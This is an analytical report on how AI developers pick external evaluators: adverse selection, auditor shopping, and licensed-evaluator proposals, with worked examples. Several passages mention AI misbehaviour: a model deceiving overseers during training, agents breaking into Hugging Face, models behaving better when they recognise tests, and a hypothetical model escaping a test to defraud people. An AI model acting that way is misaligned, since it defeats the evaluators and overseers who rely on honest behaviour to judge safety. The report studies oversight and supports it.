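# How AI developers choose their external auditors and evaluators when they know more than the evaluators do

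## What developers know and what they choose when they hire an evaluator

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models often have external evaluators test those models or review the safety work around them. An external evaluator may be a research group such as METR or Apollo Research, a consultancy, or a government institute. An auditor is an evaluator that checks particular claims, or compliance with a standard, and issues a conclusion.

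Except where a law requires an audit, the developer decides whether an outsider examines its model, who the outsider is and on what terms. It also knows more about the model than any outsider it might invite, and it can use that knowledge when it picks an evaluator, whether it has good reason to think the model safe or unsafe. Careful developers might seek out strict evaluators to show that their models are safe, while careless ones might look for lenient evaluators. Both kinds might also choose the same evaluator. Which of these happens matters to the users, insurers and governments who rely on the result and see only that a model passed. Economists developed most of the relevant theory by studying used cars, credit ratings and company accounts, and nobody appears to have published a formal model of exactly this choice by AI developers.

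### The developer's private information

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses two terms from certification research to describe what outsiders cannot easily see about an AI system. Credence attributes, such as bias, are properties that an outsider can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost. Potemkin attributes are properties that an outsider cannot detect at all without inside information, and one of the paper's examples is how extensively a developer tested a system. Much of what a developer knows about safety is of the Potemkin kind, so an evaluator cannot learn it by questioning the finished model.

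The largest gap between what developers and evaluators know is the model's training history. The developer has the training data, the rewards it used and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a model tried to deceive its overseers halfway through training and later stopped, the developer may have records of it, while an evaluator with only the final version sees good behaviour and cannot tell how it arose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies this argument to the July 2026 incident in which AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking work as an embedded evaluator when it published the piece, so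 it has an interest in the conclusion, though the point about timing does not depend on that interest.

Developers also hold the results of their own tests and publish only some of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders who read the published results rarely learn the precise conditions of a test or whether its conclusions generalise. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

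Known failures are harder to hand over in a file because staff hold part of the knowledge, such as which safeguard breaks under pressure and which fix was a patch. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said of employees that "they help you find your blind spots." Known failures also include incidents. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that number yet, but if it is close to right, an evaluator who relied on public reports would have started with a badly incomplete record.

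A developer has private information about which areas nobody has tested, even though it does not know what the missing tests would have shown. An evaluator who is given good results cannot easily tell whether the developer checked and dismissed a particular risk or never checked it.

Evaluators can also know things that developers don't. Brundage and colleagues note that developers have limited ability to foresee the risks of their own systems, and that British and American government testers found problems before release, which the developers then fixed. A specialist in biology or hacking may quickly see what the company's staff missed.

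Access alone does not close the gap either, because an evaluator also needs the time and skill to understand what it sees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers.

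### Five decisions

A developer that deals with evaluators decides whether anyone examines the model, who does it, which questions they pursue, what access they get, and what the public hears afterwards. These decisions are separate, so a developer can concede one and keep control through another. It can also make them differently for each evaluator, as OpenAI did in its November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors.

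External evaluation is mostly voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues find that participation is concentrated among a few developers. Developers face the decision again each time they update a system, and they frequently release updates without giving outsiders access for a fresh assessment. A developer that agreed to an earlier evaluation may therefore, in effect, be refusing one for its current system.

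Developers choose which organisations evaluate their models, and can sometimes approve or reject individual people. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that researchers who probe a model without an invitation risk losing their access or facing legal threats. The developer's choice of whom to invite therefore matters a great deal. Auditor shopping means choosing an evaluator because the developer expects a favourable result, or getting several results and showing the best one.

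Developers also choose what question to put to the evaluator. In notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes two kinds of evaluator. Some generate facts, for instance by testing whether a model has a dangerous capability. Others analyse evidence that the company supplies, as METR did when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. The second kind can find flaws in an argument but starts from the developer's account of what happened.

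A developer can have good reasons to ask outsiders for a review instead of their own experiments. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone may download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the model, but not to repeat the experiments. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the process. Still, the developer framed the question, and even a very strict evaluator will pass a model whose danger lies outside that question.

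Access includes time, the versions of the model on offer, documents, and permission to talk to staff. Most evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary user can. They may also get little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the model Astra before release but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Developers' decisions about access deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because even an evaluator with high standards will miss things in four days that it would have found in 20. A developer can therefore get a lenient evaluation from a strict evaluator by limiting its time.

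Evaluators might respond by marking down any developer that withholds access. Buck points out that if the evaluator gives its best guess about what it could not see, a developer with something unexpectedly bad to hide does better by hiding it. But if the evaluator assumes the worst, its ratings no longer describe the risk it expects, and the company can say that the evaluator has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, ran into this problem when it rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then called the scorecard less credible.

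The last decision is what the public hears, and the contract usually settles it before testing begins. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a questionnaire for AI companies, illustrates a range of arrangements. Evaluators may be free to publish without the company's approval once the model is released, or they may publish after the company has reviewed and perhaps redacted the text. In some arrangements, the company publishes the report itself. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require its written approval before publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists several evaluators whose reports were published after such a review. Readers can check those reports, but they cannot tell whether there are others that were not published.

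A developer that controls which results are published can give a distorted picture even when every test is run honestly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation study of how AI companies and evaluators interact, estimates that the best of N results will be roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the true average, where σ is the spread of the results. Its real-world example is Meta, which privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before it released Llama 4. For 27 results the formula gives a bias of about 2.6 standard deviations. The formula overestimates the bias when N is small, and the exact figure for independent, normally distributed results is about 2.0. Meta's variants were different models, not repeated measurements of one, so neither number estimates how much Meta gained, but both show that selective reporting can create a large bias.

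### Adverse selection

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic account of how hidden knowledge affects a market, supposes that owners of used cars know how good their cars are and buyers do not. Since buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, all cars sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. This lowers the average quality of the cars on offer, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. At a price p below 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 0.75p and refuses to pay p. At a price of 2 or more, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.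 No cars are sold, even though buyers value each car more than its owner does and both sides would gain from a sale at a price between their valuations.

This is adverse selection, in which the pool that takes up an offer gets worse because the better-informed side chooses with knowledge the other side lacks. Akerlof, quoting an insurance textbook, says to expect it whenever customers are free to buy or not, to choose the amount or plan, and to continue or stop. AI developers have all of these freedoms when they deal with evaluators. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in the market for AI itself, where responsible developers pay for safety and less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost. They count on audits to correct it. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. Audits serve the same purpose, but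 unlike a licence applicant, an AI developer chooses who assesses it.

Conflicts of interest and adverse selection are separate problems that need different remedies. A conflict of interest concerns the evaluator's own motives. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator (an outside evaluator who works inside the company) while Accenture also had a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other firms. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations cordial. Such pressures could bias a report even if the developer knew nothing that the evaluator didn't. Adverse selection can occur even when the evaluator has no stake in the outcome. If its tests are weak and developers know it, those with unsafe models have a reason to choose it.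 OpenAI's assurance that payment never depends on an assessment's results addresses the concern about motives but not adverse selection.

Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) separates this bias from the bias caused by selecting the evaluator. Suppose a system fails at a rate p in normal use, recognizes a test case as a test with probability d, and fails less often by a fraction ε when it does. The measured failure rate is then p(1 − dε). If the true failure rate is 10%, and the system recognizes half of the tests and cuts its failures by 80% on those, the evaluator records 6%. This can happen without the developer intending it or knowing about it. Choosing the evaluator at random would prevent the developer from shopping for a favorable one, but it would not correct this error.

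### An example with 100 developers

In an invented example, 100 developers have one model each and can choose between two evaluators. Twenty of the models are unsafe and 80 are safe, and each developer knows which kind it has. A model that fails its evaluation does not go on sale. The strict evaluator passes 10% of unsafe models (false passes) and fails 10% of safe ones (false fails). The lenient evaluator passes 60% of unsafe models and fails 2% of safe ones.

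In the two simplest cases, every developer goes to the same evaluator. Economists call this pooling, and it means that the choice of evaluator reveals nothing about the model. (Under separation, safe and unsafe developers choose differently, and the choice itself gives them away.)

If all 100 models go to the strict evaluator, it catches 90% of the 20 unsafe models, which is 18, and blocks 10% of the 80 safe ones, which is 8. The other 74 models pass, and 2 of them are unsafe. If all 100 go to the lenient evaluator, it catches 8 unsafe models and blocks 1.6 safe ones on average, so an average of 90.4 models pass, 12 of them unsafe.

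| | All go to the strict evaluator | All go to the lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models caught, of 20 | 18 | 8 |
| Safe models blocked, of 80 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Models that pass | 74 | 90.4 |
| Unsafe models among those that pass | 2 (2.7%) | 12 (13.3%) |
| Screening | 90% | 40% |

Screening, in the last row, is the share of all unsafe models that someone stops or corrects before release. It is separate from the number of audits, which is 100 in both columns, and from the share of unsafe models among those that pass, which is what matters to a customer looking at a certificate. Without any examination, 20% of the models on sale would be unsafe, so even the lenient evaluator does some good.

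Moving every developer from the lenient evaluator to the strict one stops 10 more unsafe models but also blocks 6.4 more safe ones. The move is therefore worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model does more than 0.64 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Few people would doubt that this is true of a model that could help someone build a weapon, but they might doubt it for a model whose worst fault is that it often gets dates wrong.

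A developer with a safe model sees a 90% chance of passing the strict evaluator and a 98% chance of passing the lenient one, a difference of 8 percentage points. A developer with an unsafe model sees chances of 10% and 60%, a difference of 50 points. Both are more likely to pass with the lenient evaluator, but the developer with the unsafe model has far more to gain from choosing it.

The example is heavily simplified. It has only two types of model, but a real model can do well on one category of risk and badly on another. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence. The example also treats the models as finished, whereas Cihon and colleagues argue that the prospect of certification can lead a company to improve its practices before anyone examines them.

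It is a bolder assumption that error rates are known. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, told NPR that it is hard to say at any given point whether current evaluations are sufficient. Stating their false-pass rate would be much harder.

The most important assumption is probably that developers know for certain whether their models are safe. A developer that has left large areas untested may sincerely believe that its model is safe, and it would then choose an evaluator just as the developer of a safe model does. Such carelessness leads to less deliberate shopping for evaluators than the example implies, and to more unsafe models whose developers don't know they should worry.

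## The case for letting developers choose among approved evaluators

Some people who want binding oversight of AI would still let developers choose their evaluators from a government-controlled list. They argue that licensed evaluators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and that the threat of losing a licence would stop them from competing on leniency. Economists have separately argued that a developer that knows its model is safe has a reason to ask for a hard test, so buyers could learn something about the model from the developer's choice of evaluator.

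### Regulatory markets and their successors

The idea of a regulatory market for AI comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019). In this market, a government would set the results that AI companies must achieve, license private organisations to regulate them, and require each company to buy regulation from one of these organisations. Unlike self-regulation, the proposal does not let companies decide what counts as good enough.

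Hadfield and Clark (2023) develop the case further in *Regulatory Markets*. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a public demand for safety into requirements that engineers can follow. Industry standards bodies have that knowledge but lack the democratic authority to settle questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable. Under the proposal, government sets the required outcome, either as a number (such as an accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle, and private regulators work out the methods. A regulator of self-driving cars might use machine learning on data from the vehicles to spot risky behaviour. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies would ever build such tools, and they want private regulators to have the same commercial incentive to invest that AI companies have.

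Companies could switch regulators, and government would have to keep switching easy and make sure there was enough business for several regulators, possibly by capping each one's market share. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because each must show that it achieves the required outcome to get and keep a licence. Government could suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of any regulator that failed its tests. Hadfield and Clark also expect government's job to become easier, because it would watch perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and rival regulators would have a reason to expose each other's cheating.

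*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission licenses private bodies, each of which publishes its own safety and security standards and audits its clients once a year. A certified developer is protected from tort liability (civil claims for injury or loss) when someone misuses its model to cause harm, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from an internal test and defrauds people. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators are not liable when customers use it for fraud. He thinks that without such a scheme, judges and juries who lack expertise would write the first real safety standards. Developers that prefer ordinary liability can stay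 out, which he regards as a useful market test of the scheme.

Fathom, an AI policy organisation, backs a similar plan in which a government defines safety outcomes, for instance on biological risk or child safety, and licenses private "independent verification organisations" to check developers against them. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, explain that these organisations would design and run the tests themselves, and that several would compete for licences to verify each kind of claim. Hadfield and Freedman expect developers to take part because verification would help them in court. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Insurers could also charge verified developers less, and large customers could refuse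 to buy from the rest. The government could revoke an organisation's licence if its plan proved misleading, it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

| | Regulatory markets | Ball's proposal | Fathom's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the outcome | Government | Private bodies write the standards; lawmakers could add targets later | Government |
| Who licenses evaluators | Government | A government commission | Government |
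| Who picks the evaluator | The developer, which must pick one | The developer, if it opts in | Apparently the developer |
| Who pays the evaluator | The developer | Not stated | Not stated |
| What happens to a lax evaluator | Government suspends, restricts or revokes its licence | The commission revokes its licence and all its clients lose protection | Government revokes its licence |

Failing to specify who pays the evaluators is a serious gap, because an evaluator that depends on its clients' fees has a reason to please them. Ball's licensed bodies compete partly on cost, which suggests that developers would pay them.

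The three proposals are not independent support for the same idea. Hadfield co-wrote two of them, and Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he published his, names regulatory markets as a main inspiration. He also points out that Clark co-founded Anthropic, which his scheme would cover.

### What the choice of evaluator can tell buyers

A licence sets a minimum standard, and developers might have their own reasons to exceed it. In the example with 100 developers, suppose that every buyer refuses a model with more than a 5% risk of being unsafe. A pass from the lenient evaluator leaves a risk of 13.3%, so buyers still refuse the model. A pass from the strict evaluator leaves a risk of 2.7%, which they accept. Developers with safe models therefore choose the strict evaluator, despite a 10% chance of failing. Developers with unsafe models do the same, because a 10% chance of selling their model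 is better than none. The strict evaluator catches 18 of the 20 unsafe models, even though nobody required developers to use it.

The lenient evaluator cannot repair its reputation by attracting better clients. If buyers accepted its certificate, all 20 developers with unsafe models would prefer it, since 60% of those models would pass. Even if all 80 developers with safe models also chose it, 13.3% of the models it passed would be unsafe.

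This good result holds only if buyers' risk limit is between 2.7% and 13.3%. If the limit is higher, both certificates are good enough, and every developer goes to the lenient evaluator unless a model with a strict pass sells for more. The price would have to be about 9% higher to attract a developer with a safe model, because its chance of passing falls from 98% with the lenient evaluator to 90% with the strict one. If the limit is below 2.7%, neither certificate is good enough and nothing sells. Buyers must also know which evaluator is strict, which is a demanding assumption.

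In this example, demanding buyers improve screening, but they can't learn anything about a model from the developer's choice of evaluator, because developers with safe and unsafe models make the same choice. They could learn something only if developers with unsafe models had a reason not to copy the others. A non-refundable fee could provide one. If passing the strict test is worth P to a developer, applying is worth 0.9P on average with a safe model and 0.1P with an unsafe one. A fee between those two amounts would keep out the unsafe models and still leave the other developers a profit. For a leading AI model, however, P is the commercial value of the whole release, and an evaluator is unlikely to charge a tenth of that. Publishing failures might work better. If a public failure costs a developer more than P/9, applying with an unsafe model loses money on average.

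In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why a refusal to disclose can also be informative. Imagine five developers whose models fail a safety test 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of the time, and who can each prove their result at no cost. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average, 3%, so the two best developers gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 4%, so the developer at 3% publishes too, and then the one at 4% does for the same reason. Buyers can infer that the developer who is still silent has the worst model. This process is called unravelling. It is almost the reverse of Akerlof's car market, where owners withdrew good cars because they could not prove their quality.

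Unravelling requires results that outsiders can verify, disclosure that costs little, and buyers who notice silence and assume the worst. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) describes related work by Milgrom and John Roberts in which companies may be vague but may not lie. A sceptical audience can always force them to reveal everything, and competition sometimes does so even when the audience is not sceptical. Buyers must also know that the company has something to disclose. This condition often fails for AI developers, because a developer that publishes nothing about a risk may never have tested for it. Its silence is then weaker evidence about the model, and developers with bad results can hide among those with none. A law that required developers to say which tests they had run would make such hiding much harder.

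Accounting researchers have applied similar reasoning to companies that sell shares to the public for the first time. Sheridan Titman and Brett Trueman argued in 1986 that an owner with favourable private information about a company gains most from an accurate report, and so pays for a better auditor. Investors can therefore treat the choice of a better auditor as good news. This works only if investors can recognise audit quality and good auditors cost enough that owners with unfavourable information do not hire them too.

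Datar, Feltham and Hughes (1991), in *The role of audits and audit quality in valuing new issues*, added owners who want to share risk with investors. In their model, the choice of auditor and the audited report each reveal part of what the owner knows. An owner can also show confidence by keeping a large stake, but this means bearing more risk when the company is risky, so owners of risky companies have more use for a good auditor. Firth and Smith (1995), in *Auditor quality, corporate risk, and the valuation of new issues*, tested the model on newly listed companies and found that riskier ones tended to choose higher-quality auditors. Risk here means uncertainty about a company's value, not poor quality. Even so, the finding suggests that choosing a strict evaluator shouldn't be taken as simple proof of safety, because a developer might choose one when its model is unusually hard to judge.

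Gill and Sgroi (2012), in *The optimal choice of pre-launch reviewer*, come closest to modelling the choice an AI developer faces before release. In their model, a firm knows whether its new product is good or bad and picks a public test for it. All the tests have the same expertise κ, the gap between a good product's chance of passing and a bad one's, but they differ in toughness τ, the chance that a good product fails. If κ is 0.8, the softest test passes every good product and 20% of bad ones, while the toughest passes 80% of good products and no bad ones. The firm sets its price after the test result.

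In this model, the firm always takes a test, because buyers would infer from a refusal that its product is bad. It always picks either the toughest or the softest test available, depending on what buyers already believe. For example, suppose that κ is 0.8, that buyers have no other information, and that they will pay a price equal to the probability that the product is good. If buyers initially put that probability at 20%, a firm with a good product can expect a price of 0.81 with the toughest test and 0.56 with the softest. If they start at 80%, it can expect 0.89 with the toughest and 0.95 with the softest. The two tests are equally good for the firm at 50%. So firms volunteer for tough tests when buyers distrust them and have little information of their own, while a developer whose customers already trust it would do better with a soft test.

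This is weaker support for choice than it first appears. A firm with a bad product can freely copy the choice of a firm with a good one, so buyers learn from the test result but not from the choice of test, as the 2010 working-paper version makes explicit. The argument also requires the price to adjust to the test result. In earlier models with fixed prices, which Gill and Sgroi discuss, firms preferred a mildly tough test or the friendliest certifier that users would still believe. Those fixed-price models may suit AI developers better, since many give an AI model away or sell it at a standard subscription price.

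Holding expertise fixed is an even bigger assumption. In the 100-developer example, κ is 0.8 for the strict evaluator but only 0.38 for the lenient one. The lenient evaluator is more generous and also much worse at telling safe models from unsafe ones. A soft test with a κ of 0.8 would still catch 80% of unsafe models, twice as many as the lenient evaluator does. Letting developers choose between competent evaluators with different standards is therefore much less dangerous than letting them choose incompetent ones. Licensing could help a good deal, because a government can check an evaluator's staff and methods before any developer hires it.

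Competition could also affect which tests developers choose. Banerjee and colleagues model two firms that each commit to a test before knowing the quality of their product. A buyer sees the difficulty of both tests and the results, then picks one product. If both pass, the buyer prefers the one that passed the harder test. The firms vary the difficulty of their tests, evenly on either side of a test that half of all products would pass, rather than settling on easy ones. The buyer then picks the worse product about 23% of the time, compared with 25% if both firms had to take the best single test. But a buyer who could assign a harder test to one firm and an easier one to the other would pick the worse product only 17% of the time. The result would apply most naturally to a developer that committed to an evaluator before it trained a model.

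All of these arguments depend on buyers being able to see differences between evaluators. Hadfield and Clark want the opposite, since they expect licensing to remove competition on quality. If it does, a developer's choice among licensees gives no information about its model. If licensing fails to remove that competition, the choice may be informative, but developers can also shop for leniency. A defender of choice can therefore use either argument but cannot get the full benefit of both.

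### Paying evaluators to be vigilant

Even a competent evaluator has little reason to spend money on finding problems if its clients would rather it didn't. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how a government could pay private regulators to do good work. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which participants try strategies and tend to copy those who do well.

Each regulator in the model decides whether to invest in good detection. A regulator that invests loses 1 before any government payment and, in the main example, has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A regulator that does not invest breaks even and catches nobody. Companies see whether their regulator has invested before they decide how to behave. They may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when their regulator has invested. The government cannot tell which regulators have invested, so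 paying them all the same amount would change nothing.

A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A vigilant incentive pays it for every company it oversees, but the government takes the money back if the regulator missed an unsafe one. With a payment of 1.2, the formulas in the paper give these profits for a regulator:

| How companies behave | Bounty, invests | Bounty, does not invest | Vigilant, invests | Vigilant, does not invest |
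|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because companies respond to the regulator. Once a regulator invests, companies that watch it become safe, so it has nobody to catch and loses 1. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty would not solve the problem, because a regulator that deters all its clients collects nothing. The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence. A regulator that invests earns 0.2, while one that does not invest loses its payment because its clients misbehave and it fails to notice. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good work.

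Vigilant incentives do not work perfectly even in the model. If companies behave safely whatever their regulator does, a regulator earns more if it stops investing, and unsafe behaviour can then return. Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government that regulates directly and detects unsafe behaviour just as well. The government deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down when the risk is too low to justify it. Private regulators tend to stop investing in those cases because they cannot earn the payment.

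In the version published in 2024, the benefits also weaken when the number of AI companies falls from 50 to 10, while the same drop in the number of auditors makes no difference. This is a problem for oversight of the most advanced models, which only a few companies build. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market of regulators.

The model provides limited evidence about choosing evaluators because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. Bova and colleagues expect that, if the market set prices, companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably. Prestige and the need to win users' trust might have the opposite effect. Bova and colleagues leave both possibilities for later work, so their results support a way of paying evaluators but do not show that developers should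 choose their own.

Vigilant incentives also require the government that issues the licences to find unsafe companies that the evaluators missed. Bova and colleagues accept that this takes independent monitoring and knowledge of the latest systems, which is awkward because their proposal starts from governments' lack of technical knowledge. A government could reduce the work by rechecking only a sample of the models that evaluators had passed. If it rechecked a tenth of the lenient evaluator's passes in the 100-developer example, and was as good as the strict evaluator, it would find about one unsafe model on average. With only a few releases a year, finding that model could take a long time.

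### Withdrawing a lax evaluator's licence

Ball argues that the risk of losing liability protection would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Suppose companies A and B both use a lax evaluator, and B's poorly supervised model causes a major harm. The commission can then revoke the evaluator's licence, which would end liability protection for both companies. A therefore has a reason to avoid an evaluator it knows to be lax, even if its own model is safe.

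The threat of revocation would deter developers with safe models much more than those with unsafe ones. Suppose that losing the licence makes a pass worthless. In the 100-developer example, a developer with a safe model leaves the lenient evaluator once the chance of revocation exceeds about 8%, because it has a 90% chance of passing the strict test. A developer with an unsafe model stays until that chance exceeds 83%. A moderate threat would therefore leave the lenient evaluator with mostly unsafe models. This would help buyers who noticed which developers had left and give the commission a good idea of where to look, but it would not by itself stop the unsafe models from passing.

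Developers must also believe that the commission would revoke an evaluator's licence. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to save it for serious misconduct. The more clients an evaluator has, the more disruptive revocation would be, and the harder it would be for the commission to act. If most of the industry used the same lax evaluator, each developer could reasonably doubt that the commission would strip them all of protection at once. Suspending the licence for new clients first, or giving existing clients a few months to find another evaluator, would make the threat more credible, though milder.

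Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that licensing fails when governments neglect it. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors, and the underfunded US oversight of Boeing before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. In their earlier paper, they find more hopeful precedents in the private certification of medical devices and in Britain's approved regulators of legal services. They would build at least part of the cost of oversight into the price of regulatory services, so that oversight depended less on annual government budgets.

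A government can compare regulators by counting car accidents among their clients, but even with more money it could not compare evaluators this way for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a strict evaluator and a lax one would both have a record of zero. For such risks, the commission would have to judge evaluators by their methods, by how well they find faults planted in test models, or by its own examinations of models they had passed.

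## The case that developers will choose lenient evaluators

Critics of licensed evaluators expect AI developers to choose the most lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), makes this argument against Fathom's plan for independent verification organisations. The plan tries to separate technical questions in AI governance from political ones, an idea he calls "attractively simple yet catastrophically flawed."

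### Scholl's argument and the replies to it

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. If someone at one agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more lenient agency. Scholl thinks the agencies followed their incentives. A strict agency would have lost market share at once, while the penalties for laxity came about a decade later and were never large enough to put an agency out of business. He adds that the agencies had government certification, as Fathom's verifiers would.

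He finds the same weakness in accounting. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. Lenders and shareholders bear much of the loss from a bad audit.

Scholl also expects little help from customers. Builders would like weaker fire codes, but buyers push for strong ones because they don't want their buildings to burn down. Some AI customers might instead see minimal checks as a sign that a developer concentrates on useful features, since these customers wouldn't suffer all the harm from an accident and nobody can predict the risks well. This seriously challenges the hopeful version of the 100-developer example, which depended on demanding buyers. Scholl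 concludes that without such buyers, evaluators would enforce the minimum that government requires and compete on speed and price.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises a similar objection to several bills and proposals under which developers would typically select and pay their certifiers. It proposes instead requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk stands to lose money on it.

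Supporters of licensing have answers to parts of this, though they don't address Scholl by name. In Hadfield and Clark's version, evaluators can enforce only the government's minimum without failing, because the public has chosen that minimum as the outcome it wants. Evaluators are then meant to compete on speed and cost. But the government must be able to tell when an evaluator has let a client fall short. Hadfield and Clark suggest that it could audit random samples of bank transactions for money laundering, or try to break into the software of drones that a private regulator had approved. Such checks could expose a lax regulator long before a disaster would.

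Scholl says government certified the rating agencies, while Hadfield and Clark say the agencies had no formal oversight. Both claims can be true, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission had recognised certain agencies since 1975 but had little power to supervise them until Congress passed a law in 2006. The crisis is therefore good evidence that licensing fails without supervision, but weaker evidence about licensing with supervision. Scholl's comparison still matters for AI, because investigators can often establish whether a bank transfer was criminal by examining it closely, but there is no equally reliable way to establish whether a model would deceive its users next year.

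On the risks that worry Scholl most, he and Fathom are closer than his language suggests. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that participation should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic, as with weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It accepts that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary part better, and it leaves open whether there should be one verifier or several. It also criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors without government licences or rules on conflicts of interest.

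Making evaluation compulsory would still leave open who picks the evaluator. A developer that would have stayed out of a voluntary scheme would now need to pass, and if it could choose among licensed evaluators, it would have a new reason to look for a lenient one.

Scholl's argument treats three problems as one. Developers might prefer a lenient evaluator from the start. They might try one evaluator after another until one passes the model. Or an evaluator that meant to be strict might soften its findings to keep a client. Each can happen without the others, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the rest.

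### Preferring a lenient evaluator

In the 100-developer example, switching to the lenient evaluator raises an unsafe model's chance of passing by 50 percentage points and a safe model's by 8, so every developer would choose the lenient evaluator if both certificates were worth the same. A developer that has done no testing, and thinks its model has the average 20% chance of being unsafe, would raise its expected chance of passing by about 16 points.

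Suppose buyers pay twice as much for a model that has passed the strict test as for one that has passed the lenient test. Developers with safe models now choose the strict evaluator, because a 90% chance of the higher price is worth more than a 98% chance of half that price. Developers with unsafe models still choose the lenient evaluator, and wouldn't switch until buyers paid six times as much for a strict pass as for a lenient one.

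This separation makes the strict evaluator almost useless for screening. It examines 80 safe models and blocks 8 of them, but catches no unsafe ones because their developers all go to the lenient evaluator. It could still truthfully advertise that it had never passed an unsafe model. The lenient evaluator examines the 20 unsafe models and passes 12. Together, the two evaluators catch 40% of unsafe models, the same share as if every developer had gone to the lenient one, but they block 8 safe models instead of 1.6.

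Attentive buyers would notice that every model with a lenient pass was unsafe and refuse to buy any of them. The developers would then have to go to the strict evaluator and risk failing. The harm therefore requires customers who pay something for a certificate without asking what it means. Scholl argues that such customers will exist but does not measure how many there are.

Lenient evaluators can attract strong clients. Gill and Sgroi found that firms that buyers already trust prefer soft tests, and Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole reached a similar result in a 2006 model of what they called forum shopping. In their model, the owner of a technology wants an outside body, such as a standards organisation, to endorse it, and picks the friendliest one that users will still believe. An owner with a strong technology can use a friendlier body than an owner with a weaker one, who needs a more credible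 endorsement.

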